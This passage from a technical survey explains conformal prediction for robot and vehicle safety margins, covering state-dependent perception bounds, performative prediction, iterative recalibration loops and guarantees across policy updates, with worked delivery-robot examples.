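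There are infinitely many paths, so Sundarsingh and colleagues also use a finite selection, but a few paths cover the possible histories much less completely than 2,000 points cover a room. Their score can also saturate, because an environment scores close to 1 if the true label of even one cell on one path is assigned almost no probability. When this happens in more than a fraction α of the calibration environments, the prediction sets include nearly every label, and the robot must treat trees as if they were cars. The guarantee also requires a sensor that covers all directions and returns a measurement for every object within range.

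### Rooms that stay the same

Both methods need the true layout and the detector's output from every sampled state or path. Collecting these by hand in hundreds of real homes would be a lot of work, so Dixit and colleagues simulated their rooms with computer models of real furniture. Simulated rooms differ from real ones, and Lindemann and colleagues recommend robust conformal prediction for such gaps. It suits this case well because the difference doesn't depend on the planner. The radius of an ambiguity ball around the room scores would therefore not depend on the bound calculated from it, though the engineer would still have to find that radius.

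Moving obstacles are a more serious problem. PwC can treat random sensor errors as part of the room, drawn once for each state, but errors that change from moment to moment would require time as an additional state variable. Binny and Dixit take up the case of reactive pedestrians, who change the room in response to the policy. An engineer cannot watch the same pedestrian respond to 2,000 different robots the way they can photograph the same chair from 2,000 positions.

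Using the maximum also makes the boxes larger, because one awkward position can set the enlargement for the whole room. Some gaps in the physical layouts were about 1.8 metres wide, and the enlarged boxes left roughly 0.4 metres of that. Better detection helps, but training the network on rooms from the calibration set leaves fewer for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the enlargement fell to 0.64 metres and the simulated robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in only 76%. At 99% confidence, calibrating on 100 rooms requires using the 94th smallest score, which is far out in the tail.

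A single global bound can make planning impossible. In simulations of a planar robot with uncertain dynamics, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) found that every sampled plan ended in a collision with ordinary split conformal prediction. With local bounds, the robot slowed down in uncertain regions and reached all its goals.

### Different bounds for different regions

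*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses local error bounds to verify a controller in advance. The dynamics are known, but the controller relies on a neural network to estimate the state, and the network's errors are unknown. The method divides the state space into M regions and scores each run in each region by the largest estimation error that occurs there. Calibrating each region at level 1−α/M gives bounds η_1, …, η_M that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−α.

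The verification tool, Verisig, then treats these bounds as worst-case noise. Starting from all permitted initial states, it computes a set that must contain the system's next state, and repeats this to the end of the run. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe with probability at least 1−α. When a set overlaps two regions, Verisig has to follow both cases.

Mountain Car has the state-dependent errors that the method is meant to exploit. Using seven regions reduced its largest reachable set from 0.225, with bounds that vary over time, to 0.115, but the computation took five times as long. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions in several dimensions, each with its own share of α. The benefit was small for a simulated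 racing car, whose verified distance from the wall was at most 21.1 centimetres, compared with 20.0 for the time-based bounds.

The word "state-dependent" might suggest coverage at every state in a region. The guarantee is weaker than that, though stronger than an average over states:

P(at every step of a run, if the state is in region i, the error is at most η_i) ≥ 1−α/M.

It covers all the states that one random run visits in the region, under the controller that produced the calibration data. A run that never enters the region counts as a success. With α = 0.05 and five regions, each region's allowed failure probability is 0.01. If only one run in 200 enters a region, the inequality holds even if the bound fails there on every visit. Such failures would rarely affect the original controller, but a new controller might enter the region in every run.

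The dependence on the controller is especially clear in the method of Geng and colleagues, which merges a region without data into the neighbouring region with the lowest error bound. This is sound for new runs of the same controller because they rarely enter such regions. For a different controller, the method would assign the lowest neighbouring bound to untested states. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with data from another controller to future work.

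An engineer could combine local bounds with PwC's maximum by recording, for each calibration room and each region, the largest error over all sampled states in that region. With α = 0.15, five regions and 400 rooms, each region's marginal bound would be the 389th smallest of its recorded errors. The bounds would then hold at all sampled states under any policy, and a poor view from one corner would no longer enlarge the boxes everywhere. The robot would have to recognise the regions in an unfamiliar room, and the chairs would still have to remain stationary.

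## Recalibrating until margin and behaviour agree, 2025

People respond to the robot, so an engineer cannot record in advance what they would do under every policy. But the engineer can deploy a margin, record how people behave around the robot, compute a new margin from those recordings and repeat the process. If the margin stops changing, it matches the behaviour it causes. The mathematics of such loops comes from research on banks and other institutions that retrain their models on data their own decisions have altered.

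### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to the resulting distribution shift is to retrain the model on newer data, and Perdomo and colleagues study when this retraining converges.

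Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data after an institution deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, meaning it is the best one for the data it produces.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one to deploy. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts the flip of a coin whose bias grows with the prediction. If the coin's own bias is 0.2 and the feedback strength is 0.2, retraining settles at a predicted bias of 0.2/(1−0.2) = 0.25. The loss after deployment is lowest at 0.2/(1−0.4) ≈ 0.33, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss after deployment. For a safety margin,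 though, stability matters most, because the bound has to be valid for the behaviour it causes, even if another margin would get the robot to its goal sooner.

Retraining converges if a small change in the model causes a small change in the data, and a small change in the data causes a small change in the next model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data with the 1-Wasserstein distance W_1, the average distance that probability has to move. They assume that

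W_1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·|θ − θ′|.

How far the next model moves depends on the loss function. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss, and β the most its slope can change per unit change in the data or the parameters. Retraining from two models a distance d apart gives models at most (εβ/γ)·d apart. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

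The paper gives a counterexample for each assumption that one might drop. In another example, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) later showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

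The convergence theorem does not directly cover conformal margins. A quantile also minimises a loss, the pinball loss, which weights errors above the quantile differently from errors below it. But the graph of this loss is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the loss lacks the curvature and smoothness that the theorem requires.

### Lowering a threshold from the safe side

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study a calibrated threshold λ instead of a whole model. They assume that raising λ never increases the loss on a given data point, and that the loss is zero at some threshold λ_safe. Their procedure starts there and works downwards. After each round, it collects data under the current threshold and moves to the smallest λ for which

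(average loss of λ on these data) + c + τ·(λ_current − λ) ≤ α.

The constant c allows for sampling error. The last term, which the paper calls a performativity guard, allows for people changing their behaviour in response to the new threshold. The guard works only if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, which limits how far the distribution of losses can move per unit change in λ.

With probability at least 1−δ, every threshold deployed along the way has an average loss of at most α, and the last one also has an average loss of at least α − Δα, so it is not needlessly cautious. The theory of performative prediction has no such guarantee for the rounds before convergence. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the miss rate and the result is a coverage guarantee. (The theorem assumes a loss that varies continuously with λ, but Li and colleagues say that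 it extends easily to losses with jumps.)

The guard can slow progress. If the errors of the delivery robot with T(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r are again normal with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, the miss rate at any fixed bound changes by at most 0.67 per metre of deployed margin. Starting from a margin of 2 metres with α = 0.1, the procedure can lower the margin by at most 15 centimetres in the first round, even with unlimited data.

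Li and colleagues tested the procedure on credit data, with simulated applicants who reduced their apparent risk by 0.3 if this would get them approved. With 2,000 samples per round, it kept the rate of wrongly approved defaulters within the target of 0.3 whenever τ was at least the sensitivity, which they measured as at most 1.38. Some smaller values of τ, such as 0.5, also met the target. They could measure the sensitivity because they had programmed the applicants' response. For real deployments, they suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the application.

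A robot would also need a λ_safe, a margin that no prediction error ever exceeds. With that margin, it may find no admissible plan in a crowd for collecting the first round of data.

### The loop as a map between distributions

Binny and Dixit start from the other end, with a planner that keeps no margin for prediction error. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the planner with the current margin and record K interactions.
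2. Find the largest prediction error of each run, separately for each number of steps the predictor looks ahead.
3. Take the conformal quantile of these errors.
4. Set the new margin to (1−g) times the old margin plus g times this quantile.

The smoothing weight g lies between 0 and 1 and was mostly 0.8 or 0.9 in the paper. The loop ends when the change falls below a chosen tolerance. The goal is one policy and one bound that fit each other, whereas PwC's goal was one bound for all policies in a static room.

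Write D_j for the distribution of runs in round j. The operation CP turns a distribution into its error quantile, and F turns a margin into the distribution of runs that it causes. Without smoothing, the loop is

D_{j+1} = F(CP(D_j)).

Binny and Dixit assume that neither operation magnifies differences without limit:

|CP(D) − CP(D′)| ≤ L_CP · W_1(D, D′),

W_1(F(r), F(r′)) ≤ L_MPC · |r − r′|.

Their theorem states that if c = L_MPC · L_CP is less than 1, the loop converges to a unique distribution D* = F(CP(D*)). They prove it by applying Banach's fixed-point theorem to the distributions. The same argument is easier to follow with the margins themselves. One round turns a margin r into T(r) = CP(F(r)), and the two assumptions together give

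|T(r) − T(r′)| ≤ c·|r − r′|.

Each change in the margin is therefore at most c times the previous one. After j rounds, the remaining changes add up to at most c^j/(1−c) times the first change, so the margins converge to some limit r*. Since T is continuous, T(r*) = r*. This fixed point is a margin that equals the error quantile of the behaviour it produces. It is the only one, because T brings any two different margins closer together and so cannot leave both unchanged. By the second assumption, the distributions also converge.

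### The delivery robot's margins on the way

For the delivery robot, c is 0.25. Starting with no margin, the engineer measures 0.6 metres and deploys it, then measures 0.75, then 0.7875, and so on towards the fixed point:

r* = 0.6 + 0.25r*, so r* = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 metres.

The distance to 0.8 shrinks by a factor of four in every round. But for any margin r,

T(r) − r = 0.6 − 0.75r = 0.75·(0.8 − r),

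which is positive whenever r is below 0.8. Every margin on the way is therefore smaller than the error quantile it produces. With normal errors as before, the coverage is as follows.

| Deployed margin (m) | True 90% quantile (m) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 0.7875 | 85% |
| 0.7875 | 0.797 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% |

More data in each round would not help, since these figures already assume that the engineer knows each quantile exactly.

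Whether the margins are safe depends on where the loop starts. From 2 metres, it goes to 1.1, 0.875 and 0.819 metres. Each of these is larger than the quantile it produces, so all are safe. With sampling error, an estimate could still fall below 0.8 metres.

If larger margins make people easier to predict, successive margins alternate above and below the fixed point. With T(r) = 0.6 − 0.25r, they run 0.6, 0.45, 0.4875 and so on around a fixed point of 0.48, and every second margin is too small. If the slope of T is 1 or more, as in T(r) = 0.6 + 1.1r, no positive margin is a fixed point, and the margins grow without limit.

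Smoothing replaces the slope s of T with 1 − g + gs. With s = −1.2, the unsmoothed loop overshoots by more each time, but g = 0.5 changes the slope to −0.1, so the loop converges quickly. With s = 0.25, the loop already converges without smoothing, and g = 0.8 raises the slope to 0.4, which slows convergence and keeps the margins too small for longer. If s is above 1, the smoothed slope is also above 1, so smoothing cannot make the loop converge.

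### How far a small shift can move a quantile

Binny and Dixit use Aolaritei and colleagues' formula for the worst quantile in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball to argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. If no score moves by more than ε (the case ρ = 0), the quantile moves by at most ε, so a constant of 1 is correct for the ∞-Wasserstein distance. But the theorem uses W_1, which limits only the average movement.

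Suppose a robot's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, so the 90% quantile is 0.9 metres. If all errors between 0.90 and 0.92 metres, along with a sliver just below 0.90, are raised to 0.92, then 2% of the runs move by an average of 1 centimetre. W_1 is therefore only 0.2 millimetres, but the quantile rises by 2 centimetres, a hundred times as far. Raising the quantile by 2 millimetres in the same way requires a W_1 of only 0.002 millimetres, which makes the ratio a thousand.

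In general, if the scores have density f near the quantile, raising the quantile by h takes a shift of about f·h²/2, and therefore

h ≈ √(2·W_1/f).

For small shifts, a square root is larger than any fixed multiple of W_1, so no finite L_CP works for all pairs of distributions. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also uses a square root, √(2·f_max·W_1), to limit the change in coverage, where f_max is the highest density of the calibration scores. In the example f_max is 1 per metre, so an average movement of 1 centimetre could lower coverage by up to 14 percentage points.

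These are worst cases. If a new margin adds the same amount to every error, as it does for the delivery robot, the quantile moves exactly as far as the average and a constant of 1 is correct. Whether the first assumption holds therefore depends on how people respond to the robot, so the assumption does not follow from general facts about conformal prediction.

Convergence requires only that T bring margins closer together, which it can do even if L_CP is infinite. The engineer can estimate the slope of T from the loop's measurements. For the delivery robot, margins of 0 and 0.6 metres produce quantiles of 0.6 and 0.75, which gives a slope of 0.25, but two measurements do not bound the slope elsewhere.

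### Yielding or going

The second assumption concerns the planner and everyone around it. Binny and Dixit justify it by noting that the solution of a strongly convex optimisation problem changes continuously, at least locally, if the constraints vary smoothly "without abrupt switching". But a constraint to stay outside a circle around another agent is not convex. When passing on the left and passing on the right are almost equally good, a tiny increase in the margin can switch the plan from one side to the other. The argument also covers only the robot's plan, and a pedestrian who sees the robot approach slightly differently may wait instead of crossing.

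Such switches can leave the loop without a fixed point. At a hypothetical crossing, the prediction error is 1.5 metres if the pedestrian hesitates and 0.3 metres otherwise. When the robot's margin is under 0.8 metres, 20% of pedestrians hesitate, and with a wider margin only 5% do. The 90% quantile is therefore 1.5 metres for narrow margins and 0.3 metres for wide ones. The plain loop alternates between these two margins forever, as in the example of Perdomo and colleagues. At 0.3 metres, its coverage is only 80%. With g = 0.5, the loop eventually alternates between about 0.7 and 1.1 metres, and coverage alternates between 80% and 95%.

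A margin of 1.1 metres is still safe, because 95% of the errors stay within it, which is more than the target. Safety requires only T(r) ≤ r, so an engineer who sees the loop alternate between two margins can stop at the larger one.

In a real city, pedestrians would switch at different margins. Suppose the switching points are spread evenly over a range of one metre, and each switch changes the prediction error by 1.2 metres. An extra centimetre of margin then changes the behaviour in 1% of encounters, and W_1 changes by 1.2 centimetres. The second assumption therefore holds with L_MPC equal to 1.2, but the theorem applies only if L_CP is below 0.83.

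The two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy with the same distance. W_1 averages out abrupt decisions by a few people, which helps the second assumption, but it does not control quantiles. The ∞-Wasserstein distance does, but it can jump by 1.2 metres when even a few people decide differently.

### Two and three simulated agents

Binny and Dixit tested the loop with simulated vehicles that start on a circle and drive to roughly the opposite side, so their paths cross. Every vehicle uses model predictive control and reacts to the others. A neural network predicts their motion. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

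One-shot calibration used 1,000 runs recorded before the vehicle had a margin. The iterative version split the same number into four rounds of 250. A third version also retrained the predictor in every round but used no more training data in total than the other two, so the gains don't come from extra data. In the table, misdetection means that another vehicle's true position lay outside the predicted region. The allowed rate was 15% with two agents and 10% with three.

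| Agents | Method | Misdetection | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One-shot | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Iterative | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Iterative, retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | One-shot | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Iterative | 11.03% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Iterative, retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two agents, the one-shot margin was far too large. Without a margin, the vehicles had collided in about 43% of runs, and such close encounters presumably made their motion hard to predict. Once the first vehicle kept its distance, the other strayed less from its path, so the errors that the margin allowed for hardly ever occurred. The one-shot planner's failed runs ended in deadlocks rather than collisions.

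The two-agent figures come from 200 test runs. One-shot calibration succeeded in 181 and the iterative version in 193. If the two methods performed equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large in only about one in sixty comparisons. The difference between 193 successes with retraining and 194 without is not meaningful, and the collision counts of zero, one and three are too small to rank the methods.

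The rounds of the two-agent experiment look like the alternating sequence in the invented example. The average deviation from the planned path was 0.59 in the first round, then 0.30, 0.36 and 0.32. The misdetection rate rose from 0.2% to 16.6%, then fell to about 12%. In the second round, just after the margin shrank, 6.5% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none in the first round and 0.5% at the end.

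In the three-agent experiment, all vehicles used conformal margins, and one-shot calibration erred in the opposite direction. The other vehicles' deviation from their paths rose from 0.23 without margins to 0.72, and misdetections reached four times the allowed rate. The recalibration loop corrected the margin in both experiments.

Iterative calibration brought misdetections down to 11.03%, close to the target, but its success rate was one percentage point lower than with one-shot calibration, and its vehicles made longer detours. Only the version with a retrained predictor improved both coverage and success rate. One-shot calibration had few collisions despite its poor coverage, as in Rahaman and colleagues' tests with replanning.

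Without retraining, the three-agent loop met the stopping rule after about four rounds but did not converge. When Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins moved away again. They tried smoothing weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the larger weights gave larger oscillations. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. A loop that met the conditions of their theorem could not behave like this, so in this simulation at least one of the assumptions must fail or the product of the constants must be 1 or more. Sampling error could make the margins jitter, but it would not explain a growing divergence. A small change between two rounds therefore does not prove convergence, since the margins may only be passing close to a fixed point.

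### Coverage at the fixed point

If the loop converges, the final margin r* is the error quantile of runs under the policy that uses r*. The statistical premise then holds for the policy that is running, and the safety claim follows as before, provided that the planner always finds an admissible plan. Binny and Dixit's coverage holds separately for each number of look-ahead steps, but the one-step bound is enough, as with the online bounds.

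The method gives no guarantee before it converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise distinguishes convergence to a fixed-point distribution from coverage after each policy update. With three agents and a retrained predictor, the misdetection rates over four rounds were 71%, 27%, 12% and 7%, so only the last round met the 10% target. Misdetections are harmless in a simulator, but a robot that learns its margin among real pedestrians exposes them to the misdetections in every round.

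The algorithm computes even the last margin from runs made under the previous margin. If the true slope is at most c and the last change in the margin was Δ, an unsmoothed margin can be too small by at most c·Δ. For the delivery robot, a last change of 10 centimetres can leave the margin up to 2.5 centimetres too small. If errors are normally distributed, a shortfall of 2.5 centimetres reduces coverage from 90% to about 87%.

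Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, bound the coverage lost when retraining stops early. In their setting, deploying a predictor changes the data, and the total variation distance between the data distributions of two predictors is at most L times the distance between the predictors. If retraining stops at distance ε from the stable predictor and the engineer then calibrates on fresh data, coverage is at least 1−α on the predictor's own data. On the stable distribution, it is at least 1−α−Lε, because the two distributions are at most Lε apart in total variation.

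Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that feedback makes data less informative. For the delivery robot, an error e in the measured 0.6 metres shifts the fixed point by e/(1−0.25), or 1.33e. If the slope were 0.9, the shift would be 10e. Since halving a statistical error takes four times the data, they find that the data requirement grows like 1/(1−L)², to four times as much data at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. The line they fitted to their simulation results gives a requirement of about 200 samples without feedback and about 1,300 at L = 0.7.

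The paper proves that for L ≥ 1, no method can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and an informative prediction set in every environment. The proof uses a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In one environment, the true probability is always slightly above the prediction until it is almost 1. In the other, it is always slightly below until it is almost 0. Retraining therefore moves the predictions towards 1 in the first environment, where the answer becomes almost always yes, and towards 0 in the second, where it becomes almost always no. For any fixed number of samples, the difference between the environments can be so small that no method can reliably tell them apart. The threshold of 1 depends on the scale used to measure distance between predictors, which in this proof are probabilities. For a margin in metres, the comparable quantity is the slope of T.

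Their advice to calibrate again after the last update must be modified to work for a planner. In their framework, behaviour depends on the predictor but not on the conformal threshold, so a final calibration leaves behaviour unchanged. But a planner uses the threshold as its margin, so adopting the new value would change its behaviour again.

The engineer can instead fix the final margin and use the fresh runs only to test it. Suppose the delivery robot's loop has nearly settled at 0.8 metres and the engineer rounds the margin up to 0.85. At that margin, the true 90% quantile of the error is 0.8125 metres. With 1,000 fresh runs and δ = 0.05, the calibration-conditional bound is the 916th smallest error, typically about 0.83 metres. This is less than 0.85, so the margin passes. A margin with less than 90% coverage would pass with probability at most 5%. The test doesn't require a contraction,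 or even a fixed point, but the robot has to run 1,000 times with a margin that may be too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this risk by seeking coverage at every policy update.

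## Carrying a guarantee across a policy update, 2025–2026

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) add a safeguard to the recalibration loop. They work in episodes, each a batch of runs under one unchanged policy. After each episode, they measure the error quantile as before, then set the next margin to that quantile plus an allowance for how much the next policy could increase the errors. They calculate the allowance before running the next policy. If it is large enough, coverage holds in every episode, including those before the margin has settled.

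### A bound that survives a limited change

The allowance comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make a neural network misread it. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, attacked a classifier of small photographs in this way, and the coverage of its 90% conformal sets fell to about 30%. Their remedy needs a number M, the most by which any permitted alteration can raise any score. Write s for the score of the clean image and s̃ for the score of the altered one, so that s̃ ≤ s + M. Whenever s is at most q, s̃ is at most q + M, and therefore

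P(s̃ ≤ q + M) ≥ P(s ≤ q) ≥ 1−α.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the bound and chooses the worst alteration, because the proof depends only on the alteration's effect on the score.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the coverage of an uncorrected bound. The old q still covers every case whose clean score would have been at most q − M, so Gendler and colleagues can calculate the worst-case coverage from the sorted calibration scores. When the delivery robot with T(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r first deployed its margin of 0.6 metres, every error grew by 0.15 metres. With normally distributed errors, 61% of the old errors were below 0.45 metres, so the 0.6-metre margin covered 61% of the new ones, exactly the lower limit.

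Finding M is the hard part. For images, Gendler and colleagues averaged the score over many noisy copies of each picture, which limits how fast the score can change. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found the formal guarantees of this smoothing method invalid. However, the planner needs only the step from q to q + M, which does not depend on smoothing.

### How far a new plan can move a pedestrian

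For a planner, the alteration is the policy update. The argument compares two imagined runs with the same pedestrian, starting position and random impulses, one with a car that follows π_j and one with a car that follows π_{j+1}. If the prediction error in the second run exceeds the error in the first by at most M, whatever the impulses, then q + M is a valid bound for the new policy. Nobody can observe both runs, but the proof doesn't require it because it only compares their probabilities. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* presents the step in this form. The comparison assumes that the impulses have the same distribution under both policies, which is false if a car that always gives way attracts bolder pedestrians to the street.

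Such an M also bounds the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the old and new error distributions. The method therefore amounts to using an ambiguity ball whose radius the engineer derives from the planned policy change.

To calculate M, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the scene by two equations,

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) and y_{t+1} = g(y_t, x_t, u_t, ν_t),

where x is the state of the car, u its control input, y the state of the pedestrian and ν the random impulse. The engineer doesn't know g but must know limits on how steeply it changes. If the car's state differs by one unit, for example, the pedestrian's next state may differ by at most L_yx units, given the same impulse. The constants L_yy, L_yu, L_xx and L_xu have corresponding meanings.

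A policy in this paper is a fixed sequence of controls. Let Δu be the largest difference between the old and new controls at any step of the run. At each step the gap between the two versions of the car grows by a factor of at most L_xx, and the new difference in control adds at most L_xu·Δu. Over T steps the gap therefore stays within A_T·Δu, where

A_T = L_xu · (1 + L_xx + … + L_xx^(T−1)).

The gap between the two versions of the pedestrian likewise grows by a factor of at most L_yy per step, while the car adds at most (L_yx·A_T + L_yu)·Δu. The pedestrian's path therefore moves by at most β_T·Δu, where

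β_T = (L_yx·A_T + L_yu) · (1 + L_yy + … + L_yy^(T−1)).

The predicted path is the same in both cases, so if the actual path moves by at most β_T·Δu, its largest distance from the predicted path changes by at most the same amount, by the triangle inequality. This gives M = β_T·Δu, or β_T·‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ in the paper's notation.

### A margin that allows for its own effect

In episode j the car executes its plan n_j times, and the engineer computes q_j with the calibration-conditional correction, which for 1,000 runs again selects the 939th smallest error. The next margin then has to satisfy

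r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β_T·‖π(r_{j+1}) − π_j‖,

where π(r) is the plan that the optimiser returns for margin r. The unknown margin appears on both sides, since a different margin leads to a different plan and so to a different allowance.

One way to solve this is by search, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call the implicit solver. The computer picks a margin, runs the planner to get the corresponding plan, measures how far this plan lies from the current one and checks the inequality. The car does not move during the search, so trying an unsafe margin only takes computing time. Any margin that passes the check is valid, even if the search misses a smaller one. This solver is the least conservative option, but it has to run the planner many times for every update.

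Their explicit rule replaces the search with a formula. It assumes that the plan changes by at most L_U per metre of margin, so that the allowance is at most κ·|r_{j+1} − r_j| with κ = β_T·L_U. This κ is a sensitivity constant: it limits how many metres the prediction error can change per metre of margin. The condition becomes

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ·|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

If the measured quantile q_j is at most r_j, the margin can shrink. The absolute value is then r_j − r_{j+1}, and collecting terms gives the smallest solution,

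r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ·r_j)/(1 + κ).

If q_j is larger than r_j, the margin has to grow, and the same algebra gives

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κ·r_j)/(1 − κ).

The shrinkage formula is a weighted average of the measured quantile and the old margin. It matches Binny and Dixit's smoothed loop when their smoothing weight g is 1/(1+κ), so their usual value of 0.8 corresponds to κ = 0.25. The two methods differ when the margin grows. Smoothing with g = 0.8 increases the delivery robot's margin from zero to 0.48 metres, less than the 0.6 metres it has just measured. The expansion formula increases it to 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 metres, which is the fixed point.

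The proof of safety in each episode is now short. Except with probability δ, the calibration runs are representative enough that a further run under π_j has an error s_j ≤ q_j with probability at least 1−α. Now let the pedestrian of that further run face π_{j+1} instead. The error rises by at most κ·|r_{j+1} − r_j|, so whenever s_j ≤ q_j,

s_{j+1} ≤ q_j + κ·|r_{j+1} − r_j| ≤ r_{j+1}.

The new margin therefore covers the new error with probability at least 1−α. If the planner finds a plan that is safe for all errors up to r_{j+1}, the car is safe with at least that probability.

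Gendler and colleagues treat the allowance M as a constant, but here it depends on r_{j+1} and hence on the calibration data. The proof still works because κ limits the change for all pairs of margins at once. M is a constant once the calibration data are fixed, and the new run is independent of those data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow M to depend on the data when they state the theorem in their 2026 paper on learned dynamics.

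A smaller margin also improves performance. Every plan that respects a wide margin also respects a narrower one, so when the margin shrinks, the planner keeps all its old options and gains new ones. The cost of the best plan therefore cannot rise, and a plan still exists if one existed before. Neither is guaranteed when the margin has to grow.

### The delivery robot from the safe side

For the delivery robot, the true quantile changes by exactly 0.25 metres per metre of margin, so κ = 0.25 is the smallest valid constant. Suppose the engineer starts with a margin of 2 metres and has enough data to know each quantile exactly. The first measurement is 1.1 metres, and the shrinkage formula gives (1.1 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.28 metres.

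| Deployed margin (m) | True 90% quantile at that margin (m) | Excess (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 0.992 | 0.848 | 0.144 |
| 0.877 | 0.819 | 0.058 |

The margin exceeds the true quantile in every episode, and the excess shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each time. The procedure of Li and colleagues also starts with a safe margin, but for the same robot its first round could lower that margin by at most 15 centimetres. Their procedure assumes a limit on how fast the miss rate can change. Using κ to limit how far the errors themselves can move is a stronger assumption, and it permits a first step of 72 centimetres.

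Plain recalibration from 2 metres is also safe for this robot, and faster, because the errors shrink along with the margin. The engineer may not know this in advance, and κ = 0.25 is also valid for a second robot with T(r) = 0.6 − 0.25r, whose pedestrians become harder to predict as it comes closer. At 2 metres, the second robot measures a quantile of 0.1 metres. If it adopts that as its margin, the true quantile rises to 0.575 metres. If the errors at the new margin are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, coverage is about 3%.

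The shrinkage formula instead gives a margin of (0.1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.48 metres. The true quantile at that margin is also 0.48 metres, so the margin is exactly large enough. An engineer who knows only that κ is 0.25 cannot use a smaller allowance, because it would be unsafe for one of the two robots.

### Why κ must be below 1, and where one third comes from

When a margin has to grow, each added metre can increase the error it must cover by as much as κ metres, so the explicit inequality has no solution if κ is 1 or more. If q_j ≤ r_j, the current margin r_j already satisfies the inequality for any κ, and the shrinkage formula gives a smaller solution.

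Convergence seems to require more. Let r* be the fixed point, e_j the distance of r_j from it, and η_j the difference between the measured quantile and the true one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that

e_{j+1} ≤ (2κ/(1−κ))·e_j + |η_j|/(1−κ).

One κ in the numerator comes from the change in the true quantile and the other from the allowance. The factor is below 1 only if 2κ < 1 − κ, that is, κ < 1/3. If κ < 1/3 and |η_j| never exceeds C, the margins end up within C/(1−3κ) of the fixed point.

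The division by 1−κ comes from the expansion formula. For a shrinking margin the factor is 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1, but the proof uses the larger expansion factor in every episode. The larger factor is unnecessary when the quantiles are exact. If a margin is at least as large as the quantile it produces, the formula shrinks it, and by the safety argument the next margin is also at least as large as its own quantile. The margins therefore keep shrinking without becoming too small, and they converge to a point where margin and quantile are equal. This works for any finite κ. If κ is below 1, the first margin can even be too small, since a single expansion makes it large enough.

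Sampling error can still push q_j above r_j in an unlucky batch and trigger an expansion. If κ is at least 1, the engineer would then have no explicit step to take. If κ is below 1/3, the theorem limits the effect of sampling error, but the bound is loose. For the delivery robot with 1,000 runs, the calibration-conditional rank adds about 4 centimetres to each measured quantile. The margin should therefore settle near 0.64/0.75 ≈ 0.85 metres, which is 5 centimetres above the fixed point, while the theorem allows a distance of 16 centimetres.

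A κ that is larger than necessary makes the margin shrink more slowly. With κ = 2, the delivery robot's margin goes from 2 metres to 1.7, 1.475 and then 1.31 metres, and each episode removes only a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.8. If κ is too small, the update can make a safe margin unsafe. Suppose the true quantile is T(r) = 0.6 − 0.5r and the engineer uses κ = 0.25. Starting from a safe margin of 0.8 metres, the formula gives a new margin of 0.32 metres, which is less than the true quantile at that margin, 0.44.

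### A car and a pedestrian, then quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to pass a pedestrian. In the version they posted in November 2025, the pedestrian walks at half a metre per second with a little random noise, and the car pushes the pedestrian away. The push can reach one metre per second at close range and fades with distance. The predictor does not account for the push and predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight on. Each episode had 1,000 runs, the coverage target was 90%, and δ was 0.05.

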